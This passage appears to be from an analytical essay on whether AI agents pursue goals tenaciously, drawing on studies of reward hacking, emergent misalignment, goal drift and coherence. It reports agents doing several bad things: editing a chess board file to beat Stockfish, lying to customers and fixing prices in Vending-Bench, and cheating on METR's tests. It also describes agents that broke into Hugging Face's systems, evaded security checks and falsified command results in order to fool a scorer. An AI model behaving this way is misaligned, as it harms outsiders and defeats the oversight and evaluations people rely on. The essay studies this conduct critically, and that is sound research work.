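Jose and Stastny's experiment suggests that the wider misbehaviour, when it does appear, does not simply come from a stronger general desire to score well. In some runs they told the model "Your only goal is to pass the tests" and said that cheating was considered aligned behaviour. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. If training had simply strengthened a desire to score well, this permission should have made little difference, and the instruction to care only about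 the tests might even have increased misalignment.

The likely explanation is that the model had already learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be dishonest in other ways. Rewarding it for forbidden or shameful behaviour then makes it more like such a person, but rewarding it for behaviour its instructions allow does not. Jose and Stastny found support for this explanation by creating a new association. They trained a model on documents saying that reward hackers judge right and wrong by results, then trained it to cheat. Afterwards, it gave that kind of moral reason much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone.

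Their attempt to remove the old association failed. After training on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour, the model gave answers that favoured cheating and defended this view in debate. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. A model's answers about cheating therefore don't reliably predict how learning to cheat will change it. The explanation needs more testing, because these experiments used one model, and Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from telling their own models that cheating was acceptable.

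Researchers disagree about whether to describe emergent misalignment as a change of character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links it to a persona already present in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations that treat models like people and argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation from training data. On either account, the direction of the change depends on what the model had already learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal response to a test question before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

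The size of the effect is much less certain. A replication cited in the persona paper found consistent misalignment in only two of twelve open models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

These findings weaken zulupineapple's claim that nothing in training would extend a goal beyond the setting where a system learned it. Maze agents pursued new objects with familiar shapes, and some language models that learned to cheat on code went on to frame a colleague. Both carried over something they already associated with the behaviour rewarded in training. Zulupineapple is probably right about chess networks, because they have few associations beyond the board, but language models have a vast number of associations beyond their training setting.

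This evidence supports only part of MIRI's argument. Training does sometimes produce aims that nobody intended, but the misbehaving models did not pursue one fixed aim past every obstacle. Their behaviour is still worrying, because a model can do harm, such as framing a colleague, without being tenacious.

We could test zulupineapple's chess-playing language model more directly by training two copies to win, one limited to legal moves and the other also able to edit the stored board. If practice at winning alone creates a general drive to win, both copies should start looking for ways to cheat at other games. If training instead gives a model a character that carries over to other games, only the copy that learned to cheat should do this, and telling it during training that edits were allowed should reduce the effect.

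## How language-model agents act when given a single objective

In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had language models play chess against the engine Stockfish, and the models could either play legally or change the board. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues, describes the study. It is the most direct test of the comparison with chess engines because the models played against one.

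### Told to beat Stockfish

The researchers told each model to win. Fortune (2025) reported that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run programs and change files on the computer. The models were therefore language-model agents that could do far more than make legal chess moves.

According to TIME's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the researchers ran hundreds of games with each model between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. The other models in that report, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, did not try to cheat without hints from the researchers. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an explicit hint that normal play would fail before they tried to cheat, and it lists the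 later model o3 among those that edited the game's files.

Some models queried a copy of Stockfish for moves, and others overwrote the files that ran the game. In one game that o1-preview was losing, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the board position, which left its opponent, Stockfish, in a hopeless position. Stockfish resigned because it scores whatever position it receives.

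Most attempts to cheat failed. Slashdot's *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds* reports a 6% success rate for o1-preview. If that means 6% of all its games, about one in six of its attempts worked.

An engine will edit the board only if it is able to, can predict the result and has an objective that doesn't rule it out. Palisade gave o1-preview the ability to edit the file that stored the board. The model could predict from its training what changing the file would do, and it treated its instructions as not restricting how it won. Stockfish could only make legal moves. This supports the MIRI employee's view that chess engines are safe because they can do so little.

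But o1-preview was less relentless than Stockfish, which plays the best move it can find in every game. A planner whose only goal was to win, and which had worked out that it couldn't win honestly, would have tried to cheat whenever it saw a way. o1-preview didn't try in 63% of its games. If it didn't consider cheating in those games, a more capable model might cheat more often. If it considered cheating and decided against it, then it had some scruple about cheating, though not a reliable one.

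Jeffrey Ladish, one of the study's authors, blames the models' training. According to Slashdot, he told TIME that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". The results partly fit this explanation. Both models that cheated without a hint had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't cheat without one, are not reasoning models. But o1 and o3-mini also didn't cheat without a hint, even though they had this kind of training, so it can't be the whole explanation.

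Several Slashdot readers thought "cheating" was the wrong word because the researchers had given the models a way to change the board. One compared the result to a child at a computer who gives himself eight queens. The instruction to win was ambiguous, but o1-preview distinguished winning from winning fairly before it changed the file, so it hadn't misunderstood what people normally mean by a game of chess. The ambiguity alone also doesn't explain why it changed the file, since other models given the same instruction kept playing and lost.

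The models in the study also had little chance of beating Stockfish fairly. The study therefore shows what some models do when they are likely to lose an honest game, and we can't infer that they would cheat as often against an opponent they could beat. The researchers concluded only that reasoning models "may resort to hacking to solve difficult problems", as quoted in Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*.

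### A year of selling snacks

MIRI's argument is about tasks longer than a game of chess. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, tests models on one such task, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent has to manage stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees, and that its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent, deliveries arrive late, and Futurism notes that even trusted suppliers can go out of business, so the agent always needs an alternative. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed.

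Manthorpe (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the agent is instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, which is about as close to a chess engine's objective as an instruction can get.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59, above the previous best of $5,478.16. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did this partly by falsely telling a customer it had paid a refund, trying to coordinate prices with competitors, and deceiving suppliers about its past purchases. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. Inc. reported that Andon Labs described the model as "highly motivated to win".

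The refund was $3.50, about 0.04% of the final balance. Many shopkeepers would have paid it just to end the complaint. An agent whose only goal is to make money has a reason to keep the $3.50, unless it expects the customer to cause trouble later.

Later models varied in how ruthless they were. In May, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. In June, the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the old tactics. It invented a competing offer to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In a contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs of the company's other business simulations.

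Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,181.87 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* described it inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. TechFeed's summary makes clear that Opus 5 set the record while running a business alone, although the TechRepublic article attributes it to the competitive version of the test. Breaking agreements with rivals therefore can't explain the record. In the competitive round on 24 July, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

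The instruction to do whatever it takes explains part of this conduct, but models under the same pressure behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Opus 4.6 has also broken rules without being asked to maximise anything. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers asked it to submit a software change without giving it the necessary credentials. It found another user's access token and used it without permission.

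Andon Labs noticed that earlier models often gave ethical reasons for behaving well, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to be avoiding the consequences of behaving badly. It declined to fix prices with a rival, reasoning that this was "risky and probably against the rules". Byrnes predicted that training could turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", and Opus 4.8's reasoning looks like an example. But a model's written reasons are imperfect evidence of its motives. Similarly, a business owner who mentions only the legal risk of a cartel may also think it wrong.

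The models may also have thought that nobody would get hurt. Manthorpe reported that Opus 4.6 worked out it was in a simulation. If the customers don't exist, lying to them may be no worse than bluffing at poker. Opus 4.8 sometimes used the same belief to justify bad conduct, but at other times it considered what punishments the simulation's designers might have programmed.

This excuse would be reassuring if the models could always tell a simulation from a real business. Suppose a model cheats only customers it believes are simulated. If it deals with 1,000 real customers and mistakes 2% of them for simulations, it could cheat 20 real people. Testing the model before release won't show how often it makes this mistake if it correctly recognises the tests as simulations.

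Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of its recent models. This could be consistent with Andon Labs' results, because a model may rarely deceive anyone in ordinary use but do so often when its instructions mention only profit.

### When the score depends on how one counts cheating

The usual harm from cheating in programming tests is that the results become unreliable. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found so much cheating in its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's abilities.

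METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, obtained information about hidden tests and the expected answer.

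Suppose a model honestly completes 40 of 100 tasks and cheats on another 20. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluators leave them out, and 60% if they count as successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol the choice made a far larger difference, as METR (2026) reported:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
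| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. When it left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, which means the model had cheated in every attempt METR recorded on them. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of agent software.

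MIRI argues that an agent has to overcome obstacles to finish long tasks. Cheating gets past an obstacle only when success depends on a check that the agent can fool. A contractor might fool a building inspector, but the bridge still has to hold traffic. So the highest figure does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could do 270 hours of real work, which would take a person almost seven weeks. The lowest figure may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have been able to complete some of the tasks honestly.

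Habits from training explain behavior on METR's tasks more plausibly than behavior in the vending business, because METR's tasks resemble the programming problems used in reinforcement learning, where cheating can earn a high score. Yudelson and Ivanov showed that models can acquire such habits without becoming very persistent. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation cases of GPT-5.6 cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

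METR believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. Ambiguous wording doesn't excuse the attempts in which the model used a method prohibited by the task instructions. METR also saw the model reason extensively about the evaluation. Recognising the vending business as a test can make the customers seem unreal to a model, whereas recognising a programming test reminds it that its work will be marked.

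METR found the openness of the misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

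### The break-in at Hugging Face

About two weeks after METR published these results, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be taking a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

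In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular security flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The unreleased model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

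Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this, but they estimate that in 30–40% of the programs the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag. The agents knew they were supposed to use only that flaw. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without it, and began looking for a way to get those flags accepted.

The agents could have submitted the flags and all received full marks, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would also examine their records and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to deceive it.

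The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason. Ninety-seven were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, 44 in exploring whatever they might find, and 21 in helping the other agents. Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

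For most of these agents, breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal. The impossible tasks also provide evidence about their ultimate goal. On an ordinary task, an agent whose goal is to exploit the flaw will usually act the same way as one whose goal is to pass, just as the CoinRun agent's behaviour looked the same whether it was heading for the coin or the end of the level. When the flaw is useless, an agent whose goal is to exploit it has nothing left to try, but these agents kept working for a pass.

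The agents were much more persistent than Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which often gave up after one trick. When one approach failed, the group tried others, and coordinating agents assigned the work. Some agents also weighed risks and benefits much as a planner would. One had prepared an experiment on the scorer, then estimated that the method it was testing would help in less than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of ruining its own task. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

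Some agents also behaved unlike a chess engine, giving up their own chance of passing to obtain information for the rest. Stockfish would never resign a game to help another copy of itself win. Many of these agents believed the scorer would already disqualify them, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the investigators also found agents helping others when they gained nothing by it. "Making the scorer accept cheats" therefore describes the group's behaviour better than that of some of its members.

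Many of the agents couldn't explain how the attack would help and joined because they hoped to find something interesting. Stockfish also examines many useless moves, but only in its own calculations, while these agents were exploring another company's computers.

### Why the agents didn't stop

The agents' instructions were clear. In the records the investigators checked, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

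A few agents acted on scruples. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but would not shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but consulted the other agents first. One objected that this would be manipulating someone outside the test, and none of them sent the email. So agents willing to break into a company's computers would not send a polite but misleading email. They seem to have had several restraints of very different strengths, but no general rule against harming outsiders.

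No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. One explained that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Agents often tried to evade automated security checks, and about 7% of the records contained command results that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive people.

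The agents' belief that they were in a test doesn't easily explain their behaviour. The belief was correct, but they also recognised that Hugging Face and the dataset's owner were outside the test. Ambiguity is also a weak explanation, although the agents sent one another requests and assignments and may have treated these as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said that their training had included collaborating with other agents in some situations.

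Training is a more likely source of the behaviour. According to OpenAI, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so some of them may have learned that using the boards helped. Experience with automatic scoring could also explain why they thought so much about the scorer. But a habit of exploiting scorers doesn't fully explain a days-long attack on an outside company, because the agents had to combine what they had learned into plans for a situation they hadn't met before.

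A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete the task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This fits if completing the task means getting a pass. It is also compatible with the explanation from training, because training may have made the agents try so hard to pass. The incident is the best evidence so far for MIRI's expectation that agents able to keep working through obstacles will treat rules and other people's property as further obstacles.

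This evidence comes from an unusual group of agents. Most ran on a research model known for its persistence, and OpenAI did not allow the investigators to publish some details of its training. The investigators couldn't run the model themselves, and the records they studied came from agents linked to the message board or the attack, so the records don't show how most of the agents in the test behaved. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' motives look better than they were.

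### Separating the explanations

Variations on the chess study could show which explanation matters most. If the models cheat because the instruction is ambiguous, telling them to use only legal moves should stop them. They should cheat less against an opponent they can easily beat if they cheat because they are pursuing a win and can't get one honestly. A model with a general habit of exploiting tests might still cheat against a weak opponent.

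Separating the task from the score would also help. Researchers could give an agent software to repair and tell it that a faulty test will pass whatever it submits. An agent pursuing the repair itself will keep working until the software runs properly, while one pursuing only the score can stop at once. If the agent doubts the researchers and keeps working in case there is a second test, the result will be harder to interpret, as the Hugging Face agents' worry about a nonexistent check suggests.

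Finding the origin of such a motive would require access to the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked for independent investigations that could trace misbehaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack took place over six days at OpenAI's offices and was not meant to cover how the agents' behaviour originated in training.

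## Whether more capable agents pursue their tasks more consistently

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were unusually persistent. MIRI argues that long tasks need tenacity, which implies that agents will pursue their tasks more steadily as they become more capable. Some AI researchers expect them to become less steady instead.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher now at Anthropic, proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single, consistent set of goals explains their behavior less well. He pointed out that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals change and conflict, and they often sabotage themselves. He suspected that smarter machines would be like this too.

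To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them made a list of 60 entries, which included animals and other organisms, well-known people, organisations and machine-learning models. One group then ranked the list by intelligence and another by coherence. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, both among living creatures and among organisations and machine-learning models when each category was considered separately.

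Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment, and it is weak evidence. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have rated a crow less coherent than a sea anemone only because a crow's aims are harder for us to follow.

He adds that a less coherent agent could still be better at achieving its goals, and suggests multiplying an agent's total ability by the share it applies coherently. In a made-up example, an agent with 100 units of ability that applies 80% of them coherently has 80 effective units, while one with 1,000 units that applies only 20% coherently has 200. The second agent is more dangerous to anyone in its way, even though it is less coherent.

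### The same mistake or a different one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the rankings with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the paper's authors. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Suppose the town council asks three AI models to order 10 boxes of tiles, and tests each model four times:

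| Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The model that always orders 13 boxes behaves as if it had the wrong target. The one that alternates between 7 and 13 has the same average error, but no single wrong target explains its orders. Hägele and colleagues call the figure in the last column "error-incoherence". If advanced AI fails mainly through bias, its failures will look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The researchers expect failures that come mainly from variance to be more like industrial accidents.

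The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, an open model. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions such as whether an AI would accept changes to its objectives. They generally ran each model at least 30 times on each question.

On every kind of task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions usually take longer, so the study also compared attempts at the same question, dividing each model's attempts into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts varied considerably more, although both halves had similar scores.

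This comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that long tasks are just harder, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A model that is unsure of an answer may think for longer and also answer differently each time. On some questions, a long argument may also be able to make several answers plausible, while a short argument can do so for only one. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget instead slightly reduced the share of error due to variance for every model except Sonnet 4.

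Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were about equally consistent or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Both bias (consistent error) and variance (inconsistent error) fell as models grew, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of long tasks as their most robust finding.

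### Networks that imitate an optimiser

Another of their experiments comes closer to asking whether a network can learn to pursue one objective. The researchers wrote a simple optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of the function

$$f(x)=\tfrac12(x-b)^{T}A(x-b).$$

The function is shaped like a valley that is much steeper in some directions than in others, and its lowest point is at *b*. From any starting point, the optimiser repeatedly takes a fixed-length step in the steepest downward direction. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. They then had each network generate its own path, starting each step where its previous one had ended.

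Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow a long path towards it. This is the opposite of what people fear from a misaligned superintelligence, which would be excellent at pursuing the wrong objective.

But the networks learned by imitating the optimiser. Training rewarded them for predicting each of its steps and never penalised them for finishing in the wrong place, so they had little chance to learn to recover from their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning does impose that penalty, and Byrnes expects it to produce the more relentless systems. The experiment is therefore better evidence about copying an optimiser than about training a system to reach a result.

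### Whether variance measures the pursuit of a goal

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM argued that the share of error from variance is a poor measure of coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence above 99.9%, but it would hardly ever make a serious error. He also argued that the small networks in the optimiser experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at the wrong point.

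A chess engine shows how far the measure can depart from the pursuit of a goal. Count a win as 1 and any other result as 0, and suppose the engine wins a share *p* of its games against a certain opponent. Its bias² is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}=\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2+p(1-p)}=p.$$

A chess engine that wins 10% of its games against a strong opponent has an error-incoherence of 10%. If it wins 90% of its games against a weak opponent, its error-incoherence is 90%, even though it runs the same search with the same objective in both matches. An agent can therefore pursue one goal in every attempt and still fail inconsistently. This arithmetic can't by itself explain why variance grew on long tasks, because it would make failures on harder tasks look more consistent.

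One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that the researchers hadn't examined whether a model's errors within a single attempt are related. Behaviour within an attempt matters more for a comparison with chess engines. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in some of its games against Stockfish and not in others, but we can't tell from this how persistently it pursued a win in the games where it cheated.

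The measure also needs a correct answer to compare the model's results with. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objective in their tasks was close to what people wanted. When an objective is badly chosen, they worry that most of the remaining error in highly capable models will come from pursuing it consistently. Their results therefore offer little reassurance about reward hacking, which they recommend studying further.

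They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising one fixed quantity, so they expect it to take considerable effort to build an AI that does. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that almost none of those behaviours include producing grammatical English either, yet language models do. Training doesn't choose among possible systems at random, so this argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments about power-seeking and chess programs. RobertM adds that AI companies are already putting considerable effort into building systems that work reliably on long tasks.

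### How fully models use their abilities

Other researchers have tried to measure pursuit more directly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has for the goal it is given. If *R* is the model's average score, *R*₀ the score of random actions and *R*\* the score the model would get by using its abilities fully, then

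$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{R-R_0}{R^{*}-R_0}.$$

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers first tested how accurately the model could find the height of a single block when that was its only task. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well while doing the full task. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15 cm, and the model's measuring ability would allow 18 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

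This score separates effort from skill. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has, while a skilled model scores lower if it uses only part of its ability. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed, even on tasks with no more than five blocks. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, two of the newest models in the study, came closest to using their abilities fully.

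The researchers also tested something closer to tenacity. A model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower fell down once it reached a certain height. The model could then start again or give up. They report that their main measure agreed with other measures of this kind.

These results loosely fit MIRI's prediction, since two of the newest models did best. But they come from early 2025, before the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers also left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses. The measure doesn't distinguish tenacity from ruthlessness either. If the goal is to make money, an agent that could commit fraud but refuses will score below 1. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on this kind of restraint.

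### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent may work hard for its goal at first and later neglect it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by having language-model agents manage a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change.

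The drift score compares these runs with runs that had no such pressure. If an agent normally puts 80% of its available money into shares that suit its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. All four models drifted, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the goal was stated simply, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly, and relatively more in the more capable models.

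Some of this drift may have been reasonable. A fund manager who receives complaints from investors should perhaps take them into account unless someone has told her not to. So an agent can get a low score because it is steady or because it ignores people.

In another version of the test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while before it could return to reducing emissions. The longer it had spent on profit, the more it drifted from its original goal. This drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the earlier text. Stockfish can't drift like this because its objective is in its code, which nothing in the game can alter. A language-model agent reads its goal in the same text as everything that has happened since, and after many quarters of buying oil shares, that text contains a strong pattern for it to continue.

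More capable models may drift from their goals less. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models and a more forceful prompt. After 32 steps on the temporary goal, most of them correctly identified the goal they were supposed to return to, but they varied in how well they then kept to it, so identifying the goal did not guarantee that they would pursue it.

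### Mistakes about the world

An agent may also look inconsistent because it has misread its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids with walls. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. On grids seven squares wide, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide.

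The researchers also trained a small network to use the model's internal activity to reconstruct its map of where the model, the walls and the goal were. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on this reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map.

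The reconstructed map was only 60–75% accurate, so a wrong move could match it by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one. Attempts to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity mostly failed, so we don't know how much it relied on the map. Still, the study gives a reason not to treat every inconsistent action as a lapse in pursuing the goal.

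Some of the errors did look like distraction. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model collected it in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When a locked door made the key necessary, the model succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected useless keys, but it learned to do so from the games it was trained on, whereas GPT-OSS-20B probably picked up the habit from a much wider range of text.

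### Agents that choose their own tasks

If agents developed lasting aims of their own, we might expect to see those aims when nobody assigns a task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small Qwen3 model read and write files, keep notes between runs and choose its own tasks. The model made a calculator, a password generator, a prime-number checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, which are all common exercises in the text that models learn from.

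The agent followed detailed instructions reliably but often gave up early on vague ones. Any continuity between runs came from its notes, so if it forgot to note that it had finished a task, it would set itself the same task again in the next run. When a user asked for something more original, it complied but didn't write the request down, and the effect soon disappeared.

This was a qualitative study of a model with only four billion parameters, so we can't infer much from it about the strongest agents. It does show that a model can be competent at tasks without any project it returns to.

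### How agents came to finish longer tasks

METR's time horizons, however, seem to suggest that more capable agents pursue their tasks more consistently. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) puts the 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the increase is still about fifty- to sixty-fold.

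Later figures are less precise. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably because the model cheated so often. The horizons measure how long tasks take humans, so an agent that finishes a 16-hour task hasn't necessarily worked for 16 hours.

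One of RobertM's readers thought it ridiculous to suggest that AI might be getting less coherent when the industry is so eager to extend these horizons. But longer horizons show steadier pursuit only if agents finish longer tasks because they are more tenacious, and they could also do it by making fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share *c* of its steps and manages to repair a share *r* of those mistakes, and that any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

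$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\bigl(1-c(1-r)\bigr)}\approx\frac{0.69}{c(1-r)}.$$

An agent that makes mistakes in 1% of its steps and repairs none of them has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. It can extend that to about 690 steps either by cutting its mistakes to 0.1% of steps or by repairing 90% of them. Its time horizon grows by the same amount either way, but only repairing mistakes involves returning to the task after a setback.

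Outside aids can have the same effect. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts and a program restarts it until it passes a reliable test, it has a 67% chance of succeeding within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The persistence then comes from the program, as it came from the clerk who asked the adviser about the swimming pool every morning. Notes can also keep an agent on a task it would otherwise forget, and the steadiest agent in Arike and colleagues' study had extra software to help it.

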